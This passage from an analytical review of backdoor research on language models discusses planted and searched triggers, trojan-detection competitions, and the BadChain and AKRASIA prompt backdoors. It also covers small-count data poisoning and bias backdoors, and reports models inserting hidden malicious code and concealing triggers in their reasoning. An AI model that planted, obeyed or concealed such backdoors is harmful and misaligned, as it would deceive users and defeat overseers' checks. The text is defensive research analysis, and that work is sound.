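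|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 85.9 | 83.8 | 99.7 | 36.0 | 17.7 |
| Fake news | 76.8 | 75.2 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 12.8 |
| Hate speech | 81.8 | 79.3 | 99.6 | 51.1 | 29.2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.7 | 84.4 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 8.1 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 85.5 | 88.9 | 99.9 | 62.6 | 33.0 |
| News topics | 87.1 | 86.0 | 100 | 43.9 | 5.6 |
| Mean | 83.8 | 82.9 | 99.5 | 49.9 | 17.7 |

Planting triggers lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on average. On SST, the searched triggers would cut accuracy from 85.5% to about 32% if the attacker could always use the best trigger for each review. The planted triggers would cut it to almost zero.

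The comparison somewhat favours the attacker who planted triggers, because that attacker had six tries per input and the one who searched for triggers had three. If three independent tries succeed at least once on 50% of inputs, six would do so on 75%. Real triggers overlap in the inputs they affect, so the true gain would probably be smaller. The extra tries therefore explain only part of the gap between 49.9% and 99.5%.

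Searched triggers were also less dependable than planted ones. Their ASR had a spread of up to 38 points on one dataset, while the spread for planted triggers never exceeded about 3 points. Searched triggers worked less well on templates containing some words than on templates with only a blank. They also weakened when the victim trained on more examples, whereas planted triggers still worked after training on 128 examples per class.

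A simple filter widened the difference by deleting any word whose removal made the text more predictable to another language model, GPT-2-large. On SST, the filter cut the ASR of the searched triggers from 62.6% to 14.4%, but that of the planted triggers only from 99.9% to 79.7%. It also lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

### Planted associations and existing ones

A planted trigger can be arbitrary because training creates the link between the trigger and the target. The six rare tokens had no particular connection with their vectors before training, and the attacker could have paired them differently. An attacker who knows the victim's labels can use a label instead of a vector in the loss to tie any trigger to any chosen answer.

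With θ fixed, every string already has some effect on the model, and an attacker who searches for triggers can only choose among these effects. Many of the strings that Xu and colleagues found were fragments of web pages, such as pieces of menus and code. The researchers attribute this to badly cleaned web text in the pretraining data, from which the model had learned spurious correlations.

If several models learn similar correlations, a trigger found on one should work on others. Xu and colleagues tried the RoBERTa-large triggers on classifiers built on BERT-large. The mean ASR of the five-token triggers in the table fell from 49.9% to 41.3%, while the mean for the equivalent three-token triggers rose from 36.0% to 38.7%. Longer triggers therefore seem to fit the original model more closely. Xu and colleagues give no random-word baseline for BERT-large, so some of these errors may occur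 because almost any inserted text can confuse the model.

The search failed against conventionally fine-tuned classifiers. Instead of filling a gap, these classifiers use a new output layer on top of a special token that represents the whole text, and training changes that token's vector drastically. Xu and colleagues adapted the search to look for triggers that shift this vector in the pretrained model. The five-token triggers had a mean ASR of 9.3%, compared with 7.0% for random words, and the three-token triggers had 4.0%, compared with 4.8%. These results fit the explanation that an attacker loses an existing association when the victim's training overwrites it, though one failed search doesn't prove that no such triggers exist.

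### Telling planted triggers from unplanted ones in generative models

RoBERTa-large and BERT-large are small by current standards, and Xu and colleagues used them only for classification, so their percentages are weak evidence about today's generative models. Attackers can poison generative models too, and the target output can be a whole sentence or command. A defender who finds a string that produces that output needs to know whether somebody planted the string.

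The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 tested this on Pythia, a family of open generative models. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers fine-tuned 1,000 triggers into a model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Contestants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80.

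The organisers scored each entry in two ways. Reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measured how closely the model's output matched the target when given the contestant's trigger. Recall measured how closely the contestant's triggers matched the planted ones. For a target with a set Y of planted triggers and a set X of submitted ones,

Recall = average over y in Y of the best BLEU(x, y) among all x in X

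BLEU is a standard measure of overlapping words and phrases between two texts. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

The winning entry in Maloyan and colleagues' comparison had a REASR of 0.987 and a recall of 0.167. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 through accidental overlap. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which returns to the challenge, uses 0.14 as the random baseline, putting the best entry about 0.03 above it. Contestants could make the model produce nearly any target on the list, but mostly with strings other than the planted triggers.

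Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, offer a reason. Their team, which won one of the tracks, started searches from the planted triggers to see whether small changes would make the target more likely. Only about 33% of the planted triggers in the final smaller model, and 5.5% in the development-phase model, were already the strongest among similar strings. A search for the strongest trigger will therefore usually move away from the planted one, even if it starts there.

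A 2024 competition had a different result. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) poisoned five copies of Llama-2-7B so that each would answer harmful requests when a secret string followed them. Contestants searched for the string that made answers across a set of requests as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The average scores, summed over the five models, were 12.0 without a trigger, −37.7 with the planted triggers and −33.4 with the best team's strings.

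Only two submitted strings beat the planted trigger, both on the same model. The stronger one came from the best team and shared no token with the planted trigger. The model tended to refuse requests in nearly the same words, and the team had searched for strings that made that refusal unlikely. Another team recovered this model's planted trigger exactly and a different model's trigger except for its final punctuation mark.

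Planted triggers were nearly always the strongest in Rando and colleagues' models but not in the 2023 challenge, probably because of two differences in design. Rando and colleagues planted one trigger per model and poisoned 25% of the training data, while the 2023 organisers put 1,000 triggers into each model. Rando and colleagues' triggers also had to work on every request, which is much harder to achieve by accident than producing one fixed string. The best two teams recovered triggers by comparing five models that shared a starting point but had different triggers. Rando and colleagues say that defenders are unlikely to have such a set.

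In both competitions, the contestants searched poisoned models, so a string that nobody planted may still work because of the poisoning. Straznickas and colleagues found evidence of this when they searched for strings that would produce a given target. Starting from the planted trigger for an unrelated target often led to a solution much faster than starting from random text. Planting the triggers may have made all the targets easier to produce.

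A string that works could therefore be the planted trigger, a side effect of planting it, or a weakness the model already had. Testing the string on the original model would identify a weakness that predates the poisoning, but wouldn't distinguish a planted trigger from a side effect. Straznickas and colleagues point out that a real defender may not have the original model, or the list of targets and sample triggers that contestants received. They expect that detecting tampering is easier than recovering the exact trigger, which the challenge required.

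*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* uses the term "natural trojans" for harmful responses to patterns a model learned from untampered data. It says they blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one, and finds very little research on them in LLMs. A defender who treats every working trigger as evidence of an attack will accuse some honest developers, and one who removes an unplanted trigger may still leave a planted one in place.

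Looking inside the model might help show whether a trigger was planted, but the evidence so far is mixed. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied triggers planted during pretraining that make a model switch languages. They identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in encoding the output language. Their reported overlap scores of 0.18 to 0.43 correspond to three to six shared heads out of ten. The trigger seems to reuse components the model already had, so its location alone may not reveal that somebody planted it.

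*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that in the middle layers, the trigger's signal lies along a different direction from the one the model uses for natural language identity. The two findings are compatible because the same heads can carry different signals. A separate direction could in principle help identify a planted trigger, but a defence that looks for language-like signals in those layers would miss the trigger.

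Some backdoors may also be impossible for any inspection to find. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes a theoretical backdoor whose trigger is a signal hidden in a text's wording without changing its apparent meaning. The construction assumes a suitable method for hiding such signals. Maloyan and colleagues, writing about earlier theory of this kind, note that published work had demonstrated provably undiscoverable backdoors only in toy models.

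## BadChain: a backdoor carried by the prompt

In the 2022 comparison, the attacker who didn't change the weights could only search for strings that already misled the model. An attacker who can write part of the prompt has more freedom, because worked examples can teach a model a new rule. BadChain, which Xiang and colleagues presented in 2024, puts such a rule into a few worked examples. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the target behaviour, as in a trojaned-model attack, but needs no access to the training data or the parameters.

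### How the extra step works

BadChain attacks prompts that use chain-of-thought, a technique in which each demonstration shows the working as well as the answer. The model then writes out its own working before it answers a new question. A clean demonstration d consists of a question q, reasoning steps s₁ to sₘ and an answer a:

d = ( q, s₁, …, sₘ, a )

The attacker turns some of the demonstrations into

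d′ = ( q ⊕ t, s₁, …, sₘ, s*, a* )

Here t is the trigger, s* is an extra reasoning step, and a* is the answer that follows from it. The original steps are unchanged, so if the correct result of a problem is 10, the poisoned demonstration still reaches 10. The extra step then multiplies it by 2.1 to give a final answer of 21. This step also refers to the trigger, which makes the link between them explicit.

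A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including its own earlier output. Given a new question with the trigger, the model works through the problem as the demonstrations do, adds the extra step because the triggered examples had one, and reports the altered number that this working leads to. The model therefore has to learn only when to add one step, because it can already solve the rest of the problem.

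An earlier attack, from *DecodingTrust* (2023), puts the trigger in the question and changes the final answer without adding a step to explain the change. Xiang and colleagues say that this generally works for simple tasks such as sentiment classification. On a reasoning problem, however, the model works its way to the correct answer, and the examples contain no step that leads to the wrong one.

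Xiang and colleagues used two versions of this earlier attack as controls, one with reasoning steps in the demonstrations and one without. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, GPT-4 gave the target answer 4.8% of the time under the control with reasoning steps and 89.0% of the time under BadChain with a non-word trigger. Outside StrategyQA, where ordinary mistakes match the target, neither control produced the target answer more than 15.8% of the time on any model or task. Since the control with reasoning steps differs from BadChain mainly in lacking the extra step, these results are good evidence that the attack works because of that step.

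Xiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 what the trigger phrase meant. In most cases under BadChain, it described the extra operation and said that the phrase wouldn't normally apply. Under the control, it said that the phrase seemed to play no significant role and that some answers had changed inconsistently. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. In one failed attack, though, GPT-4 computed the altered answer, 126%, judged that it made no sense in the context, and dropped the extra step, so better reasoning can make the rule easier to learn and still lead the model to reject its result.

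Models can learn quite a narrow rule from the demonstrations. The trigger came at the end of each demonstration question, and when Xiang and colleagues moved it to the middle of the new question, the rate at which GPT-4 produced the planted step on GSM8K fell from 97% to 6%. On StrategyQA and on a task of joining the last letters of words, the rate stayed above 90%. Shuffling the reasoning steps inside each demonstration cut the GSM8K rate to 37.7%, though the same shuffling of clean demonstrations also lowered accuracy, from 91.2% to 83.6%. On arithmetic, GPT-4 seems to have copied the layout of the demonstrations as much as it learned to add the planted step when the trigger was present.

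### The original results

Xiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which they could access only through APIs, and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, whose weights are public. The six tasks were three sets of math problems (GSM8K, MATH and ASDiv), multiple-choice commonsense questions (CSQA), true-or-false questions (StrategyQA), and joining the last letters of words.

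The target answers were multiplied results in mathematics, inverted answers on StrategyQA, the reversed string on the letter task, and the option after the correct one on CSQA. The CSQA rule is clumsy because it gives F, which is not an option, when the correct answer is E.

The attack used two kinds of trigger, a short string that isn't a word and a rare phrase supplied by a chatbot. BadChain tested each with ordinary chain-of-thought and with self-consistency, which takes the most common of ten answers from the model. The table shows percentages averaged over both kinds of trigger, both ways of answering and all six tasks.

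| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attack in place | Planted step | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 97.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 85.1 | 64.2 |
| PaLM 2 | 66.4 | 63.7 | 87.1 | 56.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.9 | 50.3 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Xiang and colleagues' headline figures measure how often the planted step appears. Every model gives the target answer less often than that, and the rate falls as accuracy falls.

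Clean accuracy hardly changed for GPT-4, but other models had some large losses that don't show in the averages. With the phrase trigger and ordinary chain-of-thought, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 30.5% on GSM8K, and PaLM 2's fell from 74.4% to 59.0% on ASDiv. A user who compared accuracy with the poisoned prompt and with a clean one would notice losses of that size.

The attacker poisoned at least half of the demonstrations in every case but one, with the share ranging from three of seven to all eight. This rate is far higher than in training-set attacks, where poisoning a few percent of the data or less can be enough, but it can involve far less text. Half of a prompt's demonstrations may be two to four examples, while 1% of a large training set may be thousands. One drawback for the attacker is that the poisoned examples have to be in the prompt every time the model answers.

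Xiang and colleagues set the share of poisoned demonstrations separately for each model, task and trigger, because too high a share can stop the backdoor from working as intended. As the share grew, GPT-4's accuracy on untriggered problems eventually dropped to near zero, so it was altering answers even without the trigger. By contrast, with the non-word trigger in all eight demonstrations, GPT-3.5 still solved 69.0% of untriggered GSM8K problems, compared with 72.2% with a clean prompt.

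Xiang and colleagues conclude from these results that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible. Four models are weak evidence for that, and PaLM 2 produced the planted step slightly more often than the more accurate GPT-3.5. They also point out that self-consistency, which improves reasoning, raised or matched the planted-step rate in 41 of 48 combinations of model, task and trigger. The voting in self-consistency would often have this effect even if susceptibility had nothing to do with reasoning, because voting amplifies whatever a model does most of the time. If a model gives the target answer to a question in 70% of independent tries, that answer will win at least six of ten votes about 85% of the time.

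### Who controls a user's prompt

The attacker in BadChain can edit the demonstrations and add the trigger to the user's question. Xiang and colleagues suggest this could be someone who runs a prompt-engineering service the user hires, or a "man in the middle" who intercepts the prompt by compromising the chatbot or a tool that formats its input.

A man-in-the-middle attacker gains little from a trigger. Someone who can rewrite every question can add the poisoned demonstrations only to the prompts worth corrupting, or skip the demonstrations and change a number in the question. If the compromised tool also carries the reply back, the attacker can edit the answer directly. A backdoor only adds a chance of failure, since even GPT-4 missed the target answer 17% of the time.

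A trigger is useful when the attacker writes the prompt once and can't control it afterward. Suppose a firm buys a prompt from an attacker, finds that it works well on ordinary questions, and builds it into a product. The attacker can't see or edit what the firm sends later, so the malicious rule must have no effect during the firm's tests and activate only when the trigger appears. The chat-template attack of Fogel and colleagues has the same structure.

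But a seller in that position can't put the trigger into the question either, and the firm's staff are unlikely to type a nonsense string or a rare phrase by chance. The attacker needs a second route into the prompt, which exists wherever a system processes text from outsiders, such as job applications, product reviews or insurance claims. For example, the attacker could sell the prompt to an insurer, then submit a claim form containing the trigger so that the system miscalculates the payment. BadChain's test problems fit this scenario only loosely, because a person with a mathematics question usually writes it without outside help. A seller could also choose a common phrase as the trigger, which honest users would type themselves.

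The attack is also easy to spot by reading the prompt. A poisoned demonstration is a few lines of text with an odd phrase in the question and a wrong answer at the end, whereas nobody can read poisoned weights. Xiang and colleagues reply that people often can't check a model's output, because the problem is too hard, another program uses the output immediately, or there are too many answers to read. Those are fair points about output, but they don't apply to the demonstrations, which a buyer could read once before using the prompt, though plenty may not bother.

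BadChain therefore requires less access to the model than a trojaned-model attack does, but it requires more access to the victim. Experimenters benefit because they can attack a commercial model through its public interface. However, that interface only lets an attacker send prompts from their own account. To harm anyone else, the attacker has to get the poisoned text into that person's prompts.

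### The re-test on smaller open models

All four of the original models were large for their time. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the attack on smaller ones, as part of a benchmark of eight attacks in over 200 experiments. Five of the attacks poison the data used to fine-tune a LoRA adapter, one edits weights directly, one steers the model's internal activations, and the last is BadChain. The benchmark mostly tests the poisoned models on classification and chat, and BadChain on reasoning problems, so it doesn't rank BadChain against trained backdoors on the same questions.

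Li and colleagues tested BadChain on three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3, using the original six tasks and a non-word trigger. The share of demonstrations they poisoned varied by task, from two of four on the letter task to all eight on GSM8K, but was the same for every model. The table gives their results in percent, with the six-task averages rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack (average) | Planted step, GSM8K | Target answer, GSM8K | Planted step (average) | Target answer (average) |
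|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39 | 82.5 | 8.6 | 42 | 13 |
| Llama 2 13B | 42 | 81.1 | 15.8 | 50 | 22 |
| Llama 2 70B | 54 | 94.7 | 38.7 | 42 | 21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53 | 96.4 | 44.8 | 56 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 99.2 | 84.4 | 63 | 50 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the attack becomes much less effective as models get smaller, and report that Xiang and colleagues acknowledged the correlation when the two groups discussed their findings. The target-answer results on GSM8K support this conclusion. But the smallest model produced the planted step on 82.5% of those problems. It had picked up the rule but usually got the mathematics wrong, so its low target-answer score doesn't show resistance to the backdoor.

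Averaged over the six tasks, the rate at which Llama 2 models produced the planted step showed no trend with size, and was 42% for both the 7B and 70B models. On single tasks, a larger model can be less susceptible. On CSQA, the 13B model produced the planted step 88.7% of the time and the 70B model 12.9%, which Li and colleagues mention as an exception. The rate did rise from 8B to 70B in Llama 3, but Llama 3 8B was more susceptible on average than Llama 2 70B. These two models had about the same accuracy without an attack, so ability predicts the results somewhat better than the number of parameters does.

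Both studies tested Llama 2 70B, but their results differ widely. With the non-word trigger and ordinary chain-of-thought, Xiang and colleagues found the planted step in 72% of the model's answers on average, while Li and colleagues found it in 42%. On CSQA, where both studies poisoned the same share of demonstrations, the rates were 66.4% and 12.9%. Li and colleagues describe their rates as slightly lower than the originals and suggest that compression may be the cause, since they ran the 70B models with weights rounded to 4 bits. Compression can't have harmed the model's general ability much, because its accuracy without an attack was about the same in both studies on GSM8K (49.6% and 50.0%) and on CSQA (70.5% and 72.1%). Sampling settings or prompt formatting could also explain the gap.

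Whatever the cause, two tests of one model differ by 30 points, while the averages for the three sizes of Llama 2 differ by at most 8. Compression also affects the size comparison, because only the largest models were compressed.

Another problem is that *BackdoorLLM* probably measured accuracy under attack on questions containing the trigger, although Li and colleagues define this accuracy as benign. On StrategyQA, every valid answer is either correct or the target, so accuracy and the rate of target answers should add up to about 100% if both come from triggered questions. For all five models, they add up to between 99.6% and 100%. In the original study, which measured accuracy on questions without the trigger, they add up to about 161% for GPT-4. If *BackdoorLLM* did measure accuracy with the trigger present, its results can't show whether the backdoor stayed inactive without it. This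 matters most on GSM8K, where all eight demonstrations contained the extra step and the model had no example of how to answer an ordinary question.

### Weight edits and model size

In contrast to its first finding about size, *BackdoorLLM* also reports that larger models are more resistant to "weight poisoning". It bases this on one attack, BadEdit, which uses a few examples (13 for film reviews, 23 for news topics) to calculate a direct change to selected weights. On film reviews without demonstrations in the prompt, the ASR was 99.5% for GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, 88.6% for Llama 2 7B and 60.7% for Llama 3 8B. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 98.2% or 91.9% depending on the style of prompt. With only two labels, 60.7% may not be far above chance.

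The largest model in this comparison has 8 billion parameters. Scale can hardly explain the 28-point gap between Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, which are nearly the same size. With demonstrations in the prompt, their order reverses, at 71.1% for Llama 3 and 65.5% for Llama 2. Both models also differ from GPT-2 in design, training data and instruction tuning. BadEdit was originally tested on GPT-2, and Li and colleagues kept the original settings, including which layers to edit. If those layers were a poor choice for the newer models, the results would look the same as real resistance. Li and colleagues suggest instead that larger models have more redundant parameters, which makes it harder to find the right ones to change, but they don't test this.

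The data-poisoning results in *BackdoorLLM* show no such resistance. Three of the five data-poisoning attacks were run on all three sizes of Llama 2, with harmful answers as the target. The average ASR was 84% for 7B, 93% for 13B and 84% for 70B. "Weight poisoning" in the paper refers to one editing method, so the finding doesn't extend to trojaned-model attacks in general.

The revised version of *BackdoorLLM*, from May 2025, keeps both findings, but together they don't support the conclusion that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoned prompts and less vulnerable to poisoned weights. The finding on prompts comes from five Llama models on reasoning tasks and depends largely on whether the models can do the mathematics. The finding on weights comes from four models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, mostly on classification, with an editing method designed for one of them. Establishing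 a general rule about model size would require repeated runs on several sizes from one family, with the same training recipe and numerical precision, and with the share of poison or the edit tuned for each size.

### AKRASIA and code models that reason at length

The models in BadChain reasoned step by step because the prompt showed them how. Many newer models learn in training to reason at length before they answer, so an attacker no longer needs demonstrations to elicit this reasoning. In *AKRASIA*, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) attacked six of these models on programming tasks. Their attacker has no access to weights or training data and reaches the victim's prompt as in BadChain, through a prompt-optimisation service or by interception.

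AKRASIA, however, gives the model the rule differently. Its prompt has one example with the trigger and one without, but it also includes direct instructions for what to do when the trigger is present. A plain conditional instruction might have worked as well without the examples, and Chua and colleagues didn't vary the number of examples. The trigger is code, such as a comment or a fragment that never runs, and the victim model generates it in advance.

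The attack has three versions. The first does not try to conceal the attack. The second instructs the model to leave the trigger out of its reasoning and answer, and the third also instructs it to justify the altered result. The last two rely on unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer.

Chua and colleagues used the second version on program-writing tasks, where the goal is to make the model add harmful code to an otherwise correct solution. They used the third on tasks that involve predicting a program's output or answering multiple-choice questions about code, where the goal is a wrong answer. The table gives average success rates in percent. The program-writing results don't include GLM 5.2.

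| Model | Writing programs, trigger | Writing programs, no trigger | Predicting output, trigger | Multiple choice, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.7 | 7.3 | 84.4 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 34.5 | 42.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.4 | 5.2 | 69.7 | 99.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | – | – | 68.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 80.3 | 11.3 | 79.3 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.7 | 20.6 | 83.5 | 89.2 |

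Chua and colleagues label the second column "clean", which almost certainly means the attacker's prompt with no trigger in the question. They define clean accuracy that way, and a model with an ordinary prompt would be unlikely to write the attacker's code in a third of its programs. The column is then a false trigger rate. GPT-5.5 wrote harmful code 34.5% of the time without the trigger and 55.2% with it, a rise of only 21 points. Much of the attack's apparent success therefore comes from the model following the attacker's instruction whether or not the trigger is present. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the trigger added 85 points, which is much closer to a real backdoor.

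The added code was supposed to leave the programs correct. With the trigger, accuracy for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen and DeepSeek stayed within about two points of their accuracy without it or rose slightly. But it fell from 95.4% to 85.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 94.6% to 80.8% for GPT-5.5, so the claim of little or no effect on accuracy doesn't hold for the two most accurate models.

The attack also succeeded least often against those two models when they were writing programs. GPT-5.5 was also the most accurate of the six on the other two tasks, and the hardest to attack on both. So the link Xiang and colleagues found between stronger reasoning and greater susceptibility does not hold among these newer models, at least for the strongest ones.

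On the multiple-choice questions, the attack success rate against GPT-5.5 was 59.5% for the base version, 44.0% for the version that hides the trigger and 4.1% for the one that also asks for a justification. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the model's guardrails. The model may refuse more often as the prompt asks for more deception, but they don't test what caused the refusals.

The researchers behind a rival attack also adapted BadChain to code and found that it transferred poorly, which they attributed to its reliance on natural language. The comparison deserves some caution because they did the adapting themselves.

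AKRASIA's threat model has the same weakness as BadChain's. The attacker handles each prompt and could therefore give the harmful instruction directly. Code offers a more natural alternative, since a prompt can include a file in which an outsider wrote the trigger as a comment, but Chua and colleagues insert the trigger themselves.

In a test of whether a reader would notice the attack, two experienced developers read the altered prompts along with the models' reasoning and answers. They identified the trigger in eight of ten cases for the base version, and in three or four of ten for the versions that conceal it. A reader can therefore miss the trigger even though the prompt contains the attacker's instructions in plain text. Two people and ten cases per version give only a rough idea of how often this would happen.

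## Backdoors trained or edited into the weights

BadChain and AKRASIA work only while the attacker's text is in the prompt. A backdoor in the weights needs no such text, but the attacker first has to put it there. Someone who contributes to a training set can add documents and hope they have an effect. A firm that trains the model also chooses the training method and when to stop. An attacker with write access to a finished model can change its weights directly, and one who controls the machine that runs it can alter the computation without changing the weights. Each kind of access gives the attacker a different way to raise the ASR.

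### Supplying data and nothing else

Researchers have usually expressed how much poisoned data an attack needs as a share of the training data. If attackers need a fixed share, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether attackers need a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents.

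The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed computing budget, so the smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double those amounts. Each dataset had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. Running every setting with three random seeds produced 72 models.

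Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model output gibberish after the trigger. Instead of an ASR, the researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is roughly how hard each next token is to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text was then noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

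The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In the formula for a poisoned training set, λ, the weight of the backdoor in the average loss, was therefore about 22 times smaller for the largest model. That made little difference, probably because training moves the parameters in small steps, each of which reduces the loss on one batch of text. If each poisoned document pushes the parameters towards the backdoor by a similar amount, the total push is roughly

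N · η · g

Here N is the number of poisoned documents, η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and g is how strongly one poisoned document in a batch moves the weights toward the backdoor, on average. The product doesn't include the amount of clean text. That amount would matter if training on clean text counteracted the backdoor, but a rare trigger largely avoids this conflict. This is a simplification, and the researchers offer a different explanation, which is that larger models learn from fewer examples and this may make up for the dilution.

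The number of poisoned documents needed isn't the same for every attack. The researchers also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the ASR again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But the model needed more examples when they were concentrated in fewer batches. When batches contained only poisoned text, a high ASR took about four batches of 1,024 sequences, or roughly 4,000 poisoned examples. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the rule, and each batch provides only one update no matter how many poisoned examples it contains.

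Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, mixing the poisoned examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 others. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the ASR. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. But for every poisoned example, the researchers added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The number of refusals therefore rose with the number of poisoned examples, and only the amount of harmless data varied independently. An attacker might need more poisoned examples if a developer added far more refusals, but the experiment didn't test this.

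Gibberish is also an easy target, since it doesn't require the model to do anything well. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas compliance with harmful requests means little before a model has learned to refuse them. They left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, and they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training. For a given model size, they varied the amount of training text only fourfold, so training on far more text per parameter is outside the range they tested.

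The researchers conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant while larger datasets give the attacker more places to plant them. This assumes that the developer's filters don't improve at the same time. Still, the amount of poisoned data needed looks modest. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of a widely used pretraining dataset, about 1,700 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model.

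An attacker who poisons fine-tuning data can obtain more useful behaviour with even fewer examples. In *Double Backdoored*, Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) attacked the code-writing models CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2. They trained the models to write the requested program but hide malicious code in it when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Poisoning 0.5% of the fine-tuning examples (about 81) gave an ASR of 76% to 86%. They also tried an attack with no trigger phrase, which activates on any request in a chosen category. With 162 poisoned examples (1%), its ASR was 75% to 86%.

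If attack success depends on the number of poisoned examples, the 0.5% figure mostly reflects the size of the dataset. The same 81 examples would make up 0.05% of a dataset ten times as large and might work about as well. This estimate extrapolates from the tests on Llama and GPT-3.5, which had a different target behaviour.

### Controlling the training as well

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) distinguish between black-box and white-box attackers. A black-box attacker contributes to somebody else's data and can poison only a little of it without being noticed, while a white-box attacker is a firm that builds the model itself and can poison all the data. They trained models with 5%, 33%, 50% and 100% poisoned data and used the 5% rate to represent the black-box attacker, rather than running a separate experiment for each type.

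The five attacks aimed to make Llama-2-7B-Chat give slanted opinions about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. In three of them, the topic is the trigger. Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) trains the model on slanted answers written by GPT-4. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with answers written by the Llama model, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer a slanted answer to its original one. The other two attacks need trigger words as well as the topic. The Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA) spreads several trigger words across different parts of the prompt, and EmbedX adjusts the model's internal representation of the trigger words.

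Das and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-nano, rate the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, then divided the rating by 10. The result is an average intensity, so it can't be read as an ASR. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the answers were extremely negative or that all of them were moderately negative. The table shows the scores for attacks meant to make the model negative about OpenAI. The unattacked model scored 0.13.

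| Attack | Trigger | 5% poisoned | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | Topic | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| SFT | Topic | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| CBA | Words | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Poisoning more of the data, as a builder can, made a large difference to SFT and CBA but none to VPI, which was about as strong with 5% of the data poisoned as with 100%. A contributor with well-written examples could therefore achieve most of what a builder did. Das and colleagues attribute VPI's strength to the quality of GPT-4's answers. They also tried training on answers that gave the model's ordinary reply followed by the slanted one. They describe the effect on VPI as negligible, but its average score for negative slant rose from 0.37 to 0.48, and its score on the topic of abortion with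 5% poisoning rose from 0.25 to 0.52.

SFT's jump at 100% is hard to interpret because the training data then contains no ordinary examples, so nothing teaches the model to limit its negativity to one topic. Das and colleagues tested the poisoned models' general knowledge but not their tone on other subjects. A score of 0.58 could come from a backdoor or from a model that has become negative about everything.

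The highest score in the experiment was 0.61, for DPO on the topic of Biden with 5% poison. That model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 46% to 21%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the attack had broken the model, and few people would adopt it. Most of the other attacks lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points.

None of the attacks made the model much more positive. The lowest negativity score was 0.10, compared with 0.13 before the attack. Das and colleagues suggest that positive answers are harder to learn, and show that they were less predictable to the unattacked model than negative ones. But the rating scale alone could also explain this result. Zero means "no negativity", so a very positive answer and a neutral one can get the same score, and a score that starts at 0.13 has almost no room to fall.

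### Writing the weights directly

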